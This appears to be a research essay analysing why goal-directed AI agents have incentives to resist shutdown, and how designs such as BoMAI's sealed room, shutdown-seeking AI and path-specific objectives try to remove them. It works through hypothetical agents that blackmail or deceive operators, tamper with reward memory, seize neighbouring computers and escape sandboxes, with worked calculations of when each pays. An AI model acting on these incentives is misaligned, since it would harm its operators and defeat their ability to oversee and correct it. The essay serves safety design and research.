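Clark argues that human override belongs on the list for nearly every goal. If a goal takes time, and people can stop the agent or change its goal before it finishes, the chance of this lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, whatever the goal is. Let *X*\* be what the agent would expect to achieve if nobody intervened, *v* the probability of an intervention, and *L* the expected loss if one happens. The agent can expect to achieve *X*\* − *vL*. For the prover, that is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80, as before.

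The claim is that this figure falls as people become more willing to intervene, if everything else stays fixed, including their ability to intervene and the resources they supply. Resources have to be held fixed because the same people may be paying for the electricity. Clark calls the resulting value of a lower *v* an incentive if the agent has a worthwhile way to reduce *v*, and "a regret where none is available". In the diagram, the two cases differ by the arrow from *D* to *O*.

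Clark also tested whether current AI systems could work this out for themselves by giving eight models from different developers the premises, without a scenario, and asking what followed. In a pilot with one answer each, all eight concluded that possible intervention lowers expected success, but only five concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely. The other three did not, because the premises described the override as outside the agent's control. That reading was sensible, since it amounts to deleting the arrow from *D* to *O*. When Clark reworded the premises so that only people's ability to intervene was fixed, and not their willingness, six of the eight models derived the whole argument in most of their answers. This is evidence that a capable agent could find the incentive unaided, though Clark does not take it as evidence about what any deployed system wants.

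The argument has several exceptions besides the very quick goals and short planning horizons mentioned earlier. It does not cover an agent that can start an irreversible process, since stopping the agent afterwards would not stop the process. An agent that stops optimising once its result is good enough may never take the risk of override into account. The argument also does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing such agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Goals that require people to flourish are only a partial exception, because they rule out killing everyone but may still give the agent a reason to manipulate the few people who control the off-switch.

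The most important exception is an agent that expects intervention to help it. In the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), a robot is unsure what its objective is and treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be a mistake, so it prefers to leave the switch working. This exception doesn't always hold. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later extension of the model in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. The exception is also hard to combine with a confined goal. A goal like "a valid proof in this file" is appealing partly because it leaves no doubt about the objective, but without that doubt the prover can't learn anything about its objective from being stopped.

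The prover could still benefit from having its errors caught. Suppose that in a fifth of its runs it gets stuck and would never recover on its own, and that the operators intervene only then, restarting it with a 40% chance of success. Their supervision adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to its expected score, which gives it a reason to keep them well informed. That reason weakens as the prover gets better at mathematics and needs restarting less often.

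## Weighing how strong the incentive to interfere is

A path on the diagram from the agent through its operators to its utility shows only that an incentive to influence them is possible. To judge how strong the incentive is, a designer has to estimate how much the agent would gain and lose by influencing them.

Suppose an agent works through 100 simulated puzzles and earns a point for each. It can solve them all, but its operators have a 0.2 probability of halting the run after puzzle 50. It expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 points. If it could influence the operators to lower that probability to 0.05, it would expect 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 97.5. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore use its influence if doing so means giving up fewer than 7.5 points in the sandbox, and will keep solving puzzles if it means giving up more.

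In general, let *g* be the probability of a halt if the agent leaves its operators alone, *f* the probability if it influences them, *L* the points it loses in a halt and *c* the points of work it gives up. Interference pays when

(*g* − *f*) × *L* > *c*

which here means 0.15 × 50 > *c*.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a similar model by Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, so that somebody presses it with probability *g*, or it can lower that probability to *f*. Thornley proves, under six assumptions, that an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably lower the probability, however small the reduction. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button if everything else turns out the same. The agent then loses nothing by tampering, so *c* is zero and any reduction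 is worth having. The size of the reduction matters if tampering takes time away from the puzzles.

An attempt can also fail. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Suppose influencing the operators takes no time, but they notice any failed attempt and halt the run at once. If the agent tries after puzzle 10, failure leaves it with 10 points, so it needs a better than 91% chance of success. If it waits until it has solved 50, failure leaves it with 50 points, and a chance of about 84% is enough. Close supervision can therefore make interfering not worth the risk, but the agent has less to lose as the operators' decision approaches.

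### How the price varies with the goal

The probabilities in this table are the same as before. Only the task changes.

| Task | Expected score without influence | Expected score with influence | Largest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 puzzles, possible halt after 50 | 90 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 puzzles, possible halt after 90 | 98 | 99.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 puzzles, possible halt after 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,750 | 750 |
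| 100 points for solving all 100 puzzles, otherwise nothing | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| One point per puzzle up to 50, then no more | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An agent that needs only 50 puzzles gains nothing from influencing its operators, because it finishes before they can halt it. Compensating an agent for the points it misses would also bring its loss to zero. The all-or-nothing task doubles the incentive, which is a concern for theorem provers, since half a proof usually earns nothing. In the run of 10,000 puzzles, the agent stands to lose the same proportion as in the first run, but a persuasive message takes no longer to write, so longer jobs make more kinds of interference worthwhile.

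The only losses in these calculations are puzzles the agent doesn't solve. Suppose the agent could win its operators over with an honest report, losing six points of work, or blackmail one of them, losing one point. If both methods are equally effective, it expects 91.5 points from the report and 96.5 from the blackmail, so it chooses the blackmail. The harm to the operator doesn't lower its score, because a confined goal gives no weight to anything outside the domain. The agent doesn't favor harm either, and would write the report if that lost it fewer points. *The Veto Variable* similarly describes an agent that might remove the people who can override it, comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence them, depending on how much it would have to give up for each option.

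Adding human welfare to the goal would leave the goal no longer confined, and might not stop the agent from manipulating the few people who control the off-switch. Clark's reason is that these people are usually a tiny share of those whose welfare the goal counts. If the welfare of a million people is worth 100 points in total, ruining the lives of three operators would lose the agent at most 0.0003 points, and it stands to gain 7.5. The argument assumes that the harm stays with those three people and that the agent expects no benefit from being corrected.

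### A universe divided into regions

An agent that nobody threatens to halt may still want more resources than its sandbox provides. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that cares about some parts of the universe and not others. They make these assumptions:

- The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each with a finite number of possible states. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there.
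- The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect each other only through this pool.
- Each region has its own utility, and the agent's total utility is the sum of these. Only the final state counts.
- The agent always finds and follows a best possible strategy.

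The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's utility is the same in every state. A confined goal makes it indifferent to every region except the sandbox. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it never uses up the resources put into it and at some point produces new ones. They prove three theorems:

1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves it enough resources for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal strategy draws new resources from that region.
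2. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without new resources from this one. If it is indifferent to this region, and an affordable cheap lunch here would supply what it needs to get more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal strategy draws new resources from this region.
3. The second result also holds for a region the agent does care about, provided that the gain over *u* is greater than the largest difference this region's state can make to its utility.

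The theorems don't establish how much the agent takes, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a toy universe in which every region contains *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently spoils it but releases enough energy to flip another bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent is indifferent to.

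Suppose the puzzle agent's own computer is fast enough to solve only 95 of the 100 puzzles, and the agent could solve the other five on a neighbour's computer without any disadvantage to itself. By the second theorem, every optimal strategy uses the neighbour's computer. If the agent's own computer can solve all 100, the second theorem no longer applies, because using the neighbour's computer gains the agent nothing. The agent might still use it, since it is indifferent to the neighbour, but it has no reason to. A designer can therefore weaken this incentive by supplying more computing power than the task needs.

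The model represents shutdown poorly. Operators in one region cannot stop a run in another, because regions interact only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is separate from its environment, and that they could represent its death only with an ad hoc rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. They also note that a real system might not be able to find the optimal strategy, so their results describe what it would do if it could.

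### Do the sceptics' objections apply to narrow goals?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two theorems plausible but not very informative. He says an agent with no concern for people would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning with little concern for their welfare. The wider argument about AI and power is supposed to cover agents that do care about people. The third theorem covers some of these, but it shows only that they may move resources from one region to another, which most decision-makers sometimes should. Showing that they would take enough to disempower humanity requires a further argument. Thorstad adds that designers could give a high weight to the region where humans live.

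These are good objections to a general forecast about AI, but they do little to defend confined goals. A designer who confines a goal deliberately gives the world outside the sandbox zero weight, so the goal gives the agent no reason to avoid harming people there.

Thorstad also suggests several fixes, and the puzzle agent makes it possible to try some of them:

- **Capping the agent's utility.** The puzzle agent's utility already has a cap of 100, and influencing its operators is still worth 7.5 points.
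- **Making the agent averse to risk.** If its utility is the square root of its points, it would give up as many as 8.4 points, rather than 7.5, for the same reduction in the risk of a halt. It would also be slightly more cautious about attempts that might fail: after puzzle 10, it would need a 93% chance of success rather than 91%.
- **Scaling the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it morally non-catastrophic.** This might rule out seizing a power station, but blackmailing one operator is not a catastrophe. The goal would also no longer be confined, because it would depend on what people think of events outside the sandbox.

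Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates having an incentive to seek power from actually seeking it, and also asks whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Nothing in the puzzle example suggests that the agent needs that much, since power over its operators is enough.

Some of the dispute concerns theorems about what most possible goals favour. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and so most disfavour shutdown, which closes off every option. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most ways of assigning rewards would now favour entering Dreamland, so a designer could make an agent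 harmless by telling it about the place. If that seems too easy, the original inference from counting goals is also doubtful. But somebody who has specified a goal can work out what it rewards, as in the puzzle example, without counting other possible goals. The remaining uncertainty is whether the trained system has that goal.

Gallow's results are also less reassuring for confined goals than for goals in general. He considers agents that may care about anything, including how they bring an outcome about. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, might prefer not to take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms. If an agent's desires are drawn at random from this broad range, they are as likely to favour one of two given options as the other. Gallow notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe outcomes more coarsely, leaving out what the agent did to reach them. Gallow's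 approach makes more sense for an agent we know nothing about. But a confined goal, by definition, does not depend on how the domain reached its state, so the coarser description is the right one for it. The calculation time the agent would lose still matters, but *c* in the puzzle example already accounts for it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, and may give something up or take a risk to get it. An uninterrupted run is such a position for the puzzle agent, because the agent could still choose to stop at puzzle 50. It would give something up for the extra range if it wanted to solve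 all 100 puzzles, but not if it needed only 50.

Power in this sense doesn't always predict what an agent will do, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could do so for agents with unknown goals. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely, so the two need different kinds of power. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behavior best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, unless its prospects are already very good or pursuing power would require large sacrifices.

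The exception for good prospects is the best argument for narrow goals in this debate. The puzzle agent already expects 90 points out of a possible 100, so complete control of the world would add at most 10. If the risk of a halt were 1%, control would add half a point. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no comparable limit on what it could gain. But a small possible gain protects people only if the agent would lose more than that by interfering, and an agent that has finished its work may lose nothing.

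### Endless checking

Once the agent has attempted puzzle 100, it has no puzzles left to forgo. If it still thinks it may have made a mistake, it faces the over-verification problem, because it can raise its expected score by checking its answers, just as Bostrom's AI can keep recounting its ten paperclips.

Suppose the puzzle agent expects 99.9 points when it finishes, and each round of checking halves the remaining expected error. Its expected score rises to 99.95, then 99.975, and so on without ever reaching 100. Further checking can add only a tenth of a point in total, but if it carries no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop. The second theorem of the regions model implies that the agent would also take any outside resource that improved its checks, if taking it carried no penalty. Being switched off would lower its expected score by at most a tenth of a point, but the agent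 could still have an incentive to prevent it, since doing so might not lower its score.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on such failures, suggests a research project to find better ways to specify limited goals. There are several options, each with a weakness.

A deadline makes later checks worthless, as it did for the paperclips, but its wording matters. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve itself first, because that would delay the milk. After the delivery, though, it may doubt that it brought the right thing, and if late milk is better than none, it has a reason to keep checking. If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, that reason disappears once the ten minutes are up. But if the deadline is generous, an agent that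 finishes early still has time to keep checking.

A recurring goal discourages an agent from endlessly checking its answers, but it also strengthens the agent's incentive to interfere with its operators' decisions. Suppose the agent can earn one point for each of 100 new puzzles on each of the next 300 days, and that seizing extra computers to check today's answers carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of permanent shutdown. The expected loss is 0.001 × 30,000 = 30 points, far more than the tenth of a point it could gain by checking. But if the agent already faces a 1% risk of immediate, permanent shutdown, removing that risk would be worth 300 points, or three full days of puzzles.

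A designer could also penalize the agent for effort. With a penalty of 0.01 points per round of checking, the agent in the example would stop after three rounds, because the fourth would gain it only about 0.006 points. The penalty has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, or the agent could avoid the penalty by starting a program on somebody else's computer to do the checking.

Finally, the agent could satisfice, which means accepting any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. The threshold has to be reachable through ordinary work. In the original puzzle example, the agent can meet a threshold of 90 by solving puzzles, but it would have to influence its operators to meet a threshold of 95. Blackmail, with an expected score of 96.5, would also be acceptable at a threshold of 90. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building another powerful agent to pursue the goal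 would also be a sure way to satisfice. A designer who relies on a threshold therefore also has to control which acceptable plan the agent chooses.

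## Isolating the agent so that it cannot affect those events

If an agent can affect its utility through the outside world, its designer can try to block that path physically. Cohen and colleagues developed a detailed design of this kind, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) later extended the analysis. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so its goal is reward. A reinforcement learner that could take over the world could set its own reward to the maximum and keep it there. BoMAI runs in a sealed room, which is supposed to make a takeover worthless to it.

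### The room

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode only.

The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator comes in and starts it, which locks the door again. A time limit stops an episode from going on forever.

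The operator is there to score the agent's work, not as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could replace him for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that scores a research proposal.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch the building. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it to block radio waves. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and he types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They consider the risk to the operator smaller than that of coal mining, and think a nation or a large company could easily afford the building.

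They even ask whether the operator could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that he couldn't, since a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years. Sound is a more serious problem, because it can travel through whatever solid support holds up the glass box. They suggest noise cancellation but leave the engineering unsolved.

### Why outside power earns nothing

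Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent has earned the maximum of 30 points in the first 30 steps. It could now try to persuade the operator to go out and give it control of a thousand data centres. But the operator has to open the door to leave, which fixes the agent's score at 30, while if he stays it can earn up to 70 more points. The data centres might help the agent earn more in later episodes, but its goal covers only this one.

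The same is true of any other plan that works through the outside world, because its results would come too late to change the current episode's reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over the outside world, though it may still have a stake in it. For example, a power cut halfway through the episode would reduce its reward, but it can't affect the electricity supply until the episode is over, when the supply no longer matters to it.

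A deadline and a boundary were enough for the theorem prover only in a run too short for light to travel out and back. BoMAI's walls are meant to have the same effect for an episode of any length, but they have to keep working for the whole episode, against an agent that may be much better than its designers at finding leaks.

### What the agent has to believe

Isolating the agent helps only if the agent believes it is isolated. If it wrongly believes that outside power would raise its reward, it will seek that power.

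Cohen and colleagues identify one such belief that ordinary experience might never correct. They point out that rewards are stored in computer memory, which can be changed, although the argument above treats them as fixed once the door opens. The agent could believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, these hypotheses predict the same rewards, but they lead to different plans. An agent that believes the second might trick the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that overwrites the cell with the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may behave badly even when the causal diagram of its situation looks reassuring.

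BoMAI learns using a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from the agent's text. It gives each model a starting probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At the start of an episode, it picks the single most probable model and plans with that.

In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses the text instead. The more the agent expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to have one. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post about an early version of the design, Cohen explains that he wanted a person to do the exploring because an agent exploring purely out of curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether that brought it high reward.

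The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it calls on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many alternatives. Nobody could run such a program, and Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical guide for practical systems that don't exist yet.

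### Penalising memory

Since the evidence can't separate the two beliefs about reward, the starting probabilities have to do it. In BoMAI each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it predicts replies and rewards, using a working tape with only *ℓ* cells.
- Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape but can't make any predictions.

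In the 2020 version, a model's starting probability is proportional to *β*^*ℓ* times a factor that depends on the particular program, where *β* is between 0 and 1. The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding one memory cell. A machine with *S* states therefore uses the equivalent of *ℓ* + log₂ *S* cells. If *β* is ½, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts out about a thousand times less probable, other things being equal, and that ratio doesn't change if the two models always make the same predictions.

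This penalty favours models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. No effect of the agent's actions can return from outside the room before the episode ends, so an accurate model can leave the outside world unchanged until then and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. A model in which some outside process alters the reward has to output the episode's rewards during the episode, so it must use the short tape to compute what the operator will do after he leaves and the consequences.

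Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the quantity it uses as reward does not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any non-benign model needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world does, if it predicts accurately enough given how the agent actually behaves.

The safety theorem follows in three steps:

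1. The agent eventually settles on models that accurately predict the results of its own behaviour.
2. By the assumption, any such model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
3. If the penalty is harsh enough, the agent very probably stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one.

So from some episode onwards, the agent very probably plans only with benign models. The probability that such an episode exists approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0. The proof of the third step also shows that if *β* is small enough that the starting odds favour the true model by more than 1,000 to 1 over all the models that need more memory combined, there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent keeps returning to those models forever.

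### What "eventually" leaves unprotected

The theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins, and observers couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour that it had begun. The memory penalty helps only against models that need a lot of memory. A crude model might need very little and still wrongly predict that gaining power in the outside world would benefit the agent. The agent may plan with that model until experience contradicts the prediction.

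Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this early period is safe too. The agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. They themselves call the argument hand-waving. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a system that had already read most of the internet would know a lot about the outside world before its first episode.

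Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He argued that a bad model loses probability whenever its predictions turn out to be wrong, so the agent can act on a mistaken incentive to corrupt its memory only finitely many times. A guarantee about the long run should therefore hold even without a special construction. Christiano thought Cohen was aiming for a stronger result than his theorem established. Cohen replied that his construction was meant to eliminate the bad models without the agent having to try the dangerous plans.

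That would be a real advantage, because limiting disasters to a finite number doesn't help if the first one is irreversible. But Cohen accepted that the agent might not be benign for some period. He had considered leaving the mentor in charge until that period ended, but in that version of the design, a longer apprenticeship also delayed one of the dates he was waiting for. He couldn't think of a plausible dangerous model for that period, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell problem. The published versions rely on a different prior and different assumptions, but their guarantee still covers only the long run.

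A harsher penalty also has a drawback. The true world-model has to represent a room with a person in it, which takes a good deal of memory, so a harsher penalty lowers that model's starting probability too. Cohen and colleagues' limit on how much mentoring the agent needs is inversely proportional to that probability, so a designer who wants more certainty about the long run may have to wait longer for it.

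### Ten control problems

The theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, for which Cohen and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence. They tested a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. Their data came from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems for reinforcement learning. For each problem, they picked the entry with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured each environment's size by the number of variables that describe its state, and memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

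This gave ten data points, all from simple control problems. Balancing a pole on a cart has four state variables, and the smallest good network was 24 units wide. A simulated two-legged walker has 24 variables and needed 400 units. Problems with more variables tended to need wider networks, but not always. Swinging up a pendulum has three variables and needed 8 units, while driving a car up a hill has two and needed 20. The same walker on a harder course needed 1,600 units, still with 24 variables.

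This is very weak evidence about the assumption. The people who entered the leaderboard were trying to score well and had no particular reason to keep their networks small. A network can also control a walker without predicting the walker's world, and beating the median falls far short of the near-perfect accuracy the theorem requires. Most importantly, the assumption compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the world around it, whereas the pole and the walker are different problems. Cohen and colleagues say that a better test would use one environment that contains another, but that they found no such data. They present the exercise mainly as a sign that the assumption is testable.

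### The operator is still in the room

Even if the isolation works and the agent believes it does, the agent can still affect its reward by influencing the operator. It has a reason to keep him in the room, since it gets no reward for any step after he leaves. In the comments on the forum post, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent can expect more reward by saying no, because otherwise he will leave. With 30 points earned and 70 still available, an honest answer could lose it most of the possible reward. Cohen replied that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

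The agent also has a reason to please the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is rewarded for convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Wei Dai added that the agent would hack the operator's mind if that were possible and raised its reward. "Unambitious" describes the agent's interest in the outside world, so the term doesn't imply that the operator is safe. If the operator leaves with a false belief or a flawed drug design, the damage happens outside, and the agent had no reason to prevent it.

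Cohen and colleagues regard deception in the room as a safe failure, because people can discover it and try again. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the operators can use what they learned to ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. This works for mistakes that show up in time and do limited harm, but it would not work for a proposal that seems fine until somebody has built it on a large scale.

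They also describe two variants that might produce more truthful answers:

- In one, two agents debate a yes-or-no question inside the room. One gets the reward if the operator decides "yes" and the other if he decides "no", and both lose if the door opens early. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, but a judge may still fall for the more persuasive side.
- In the other, the agent earns its score by improving the operator's predictions. The operator gives a probability *p* that some event will happen. The agent wants to maximise log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so it gains by moving him towards the truth. It learns how events turn out from a log that it treats as independent of its own actions, so it sees no point in rigging the log. Without the sealed room, this agent would have a reason to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

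Blackmail worries them more. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. They give two reasons for thinking this is not extremely dangerous. The agent can carry out a threat only through what the operator does after he leaves, so he can defeat it by doing nothing outside. A threat of worldwide catastrophe is also probably not the agent's most credible one.

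The advice to do nothing works best when the operator knows he is being threatened, but Cohen and colleagues mention that he might act as the agent's instrument without knowing it. Doing nothing also means discarding the episode's work, and people built the room to get answers they could use. It can't undo what the operator has already done with earlier answers. Still, the advice shows that a threat works only if the operator later cooperates, which leaves the agent in a much weaker position than one with an internet connection.

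### Making escape end in shutdown

BoMAI's safety depends on its containment. Other researchers assume that a capable enough AI will escape any containment, and try to design it to shut itself down when it does. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work from the AI by making shutdown hard to reach and offering it as a reward for completed tasks.

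The obstacles also serve as tripwires for dangerous abilities. For example, the designers could lock a robot in a room and put a clearly marked shutdown button in the room next door. If the robot gets out, it goes straight to the button. If the designers are worried about hacking, they could put the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so that an AI that learns to break the code will use this ability to switch itself off.

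This removes the usual reason to resist being unplugged, and it also helps with endless checking, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything. But if the AI fears that a failed attempt would be its last, it might still want to disempower people before it tries. Goldstein and Robinson reply that attacking people is riskier than making a reasonable attempt, and that people who noticed an attack could let it shut down. The details of the goal also matter, because an AI that expects to be switched on again may set up defences to protect itself while it is off, and one that counts its copies as itself may try to destroy them all.

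A shutdown-seeking AI has as much of a stake in its operators' choices as Omohundro's chess robot does, but in the opposite direction. For this reason, Soares and colleagues objected that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. In an earlier draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that the only result would be a shutdown, after which people could start again with another AI. That overlooks what the AI might do to get shut down, such as making threats or committing sabotage. In the published paper, they take the problem more seriously. They give the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that somebody will turn it off. The designers could respond with a slow shutdown, cutting its computing power until it can do almost nothing but is not fully off. Misbehaving would then be a worse way for the AI to get shut down than drawing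 the animals.

Goldstein and Robinson also admit that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it is not fully corrigible. It might also build other AIs to help with its tasks, and these would be dangerous if they didn't share the goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because it would worry about losing control of its assistants just as people do. But an AI that will soon be shut down has little reason to care what its assistants do afterwards.

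Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible, with a shutdown button in the space between them. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help people through a restricted interface, such as text messages.

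The inner sandbox should be weak enough that an AI with any ability that worries the designers can escape it. To guard against unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit to it will let it out. To guard against manipulation, they could also let the AI out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles must be easier than manipulating the operators, or the AI might be able to manipulate people but not get out. The proposal is more practical than BoMAI's room because the AI can talk to the world while it works, but the designers have to think of every dangerous ability in advance.

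Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and ended the programme. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and lists several ways they could fail. If ability jumped suddenly, there would be no earlier shutdown to serve as a warning. An AI trained to finish every task might delay shutting down until it had finished its secondary task, possibly making major changes to the world in the process. People might also come to depend on an AI that works for years, then solves a puzzle and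 switches itself off, so the puzzles should be ones that an AI solves either at once or never.

The fourth condition depends entirely on the developers. An AI that shuts itself down stops earning money, and the quickest way to get it working again is to strengthen the inner sandbox. If the developers do this after every shutdown, they may eventually have an AI that can manipulate them more easily than it can reach the button.

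## Changing the objective so that influence over operators does not count

An agent that sends reports to its operators can influence them, and most designers want those reports. Designers can keep the reports and change the objective so that the agent gains nothing by using them to avoid being halted. Some methods leave the operators' reactions out of the agent's calculations. Others compensate the agent for what it loses when people intervene, or score each action as though nobody could intervene.

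### Holding the operators' choice fixed in the calculation

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, starts with recommender systems, which can earn more reward for clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable. Designers would like to prevent this, but they can't reward a system for giving people the right tastes, because nobody knows how to specify those. The paper calls a variable "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. An operator's decision to halt a run is delicate in this sense. To reward the right decision, a designer would have to know in advance when the agent should be stopped.

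The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate variable, *Z*.
2. Pick a default action and work out the value *Z* would have if the agent took it. This is its natural value.
3. For each action the agent might take, calculate the resulting score with *Z* held at its natural value and everything else free to respond.
4. Choose the action with the highest score.

This is the formula for a causally local goal, except that the designer freezes only the marked variables rather than the whole outside world. A theorem prover could therefore get credit for asking a mathematician for a lemma, but not for persuading its operators not to halt it.

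The agent with 100 puzzles expects 90 points if it leaves its operators alone and up to 97.5 if it influences them. A path-specific objective keeps the chance of a halt at 20% in every calculation. If influencing the operators takes up three points' worth of work, the agent then expects 87 points, so it keeps solving puzzles.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the natural value. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy and see what happens to *Z*. For the puzzle agent, this could mean simulating a run in which it only solves puzzles. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how *Z* usually changes, perhaps based on a record that operators halt one run in five, or freeze *Z* at its present value, which could mean assuming that a run in progress will continue. Whichever method the designer uses, the value must not depend on the action under evaluation,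 or the incentive comes back.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. When the experimenters gave this agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often want an agent to behave like this, adapting to changes in the person's position but never moving the person as a means to its goal.

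A designer could have handled the ice cream by penalizing barging. The other experiment, a simulation of ten types of user and ten types of article, has no such easy fix. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. The experimenters marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. All three ways of setting the natural value slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

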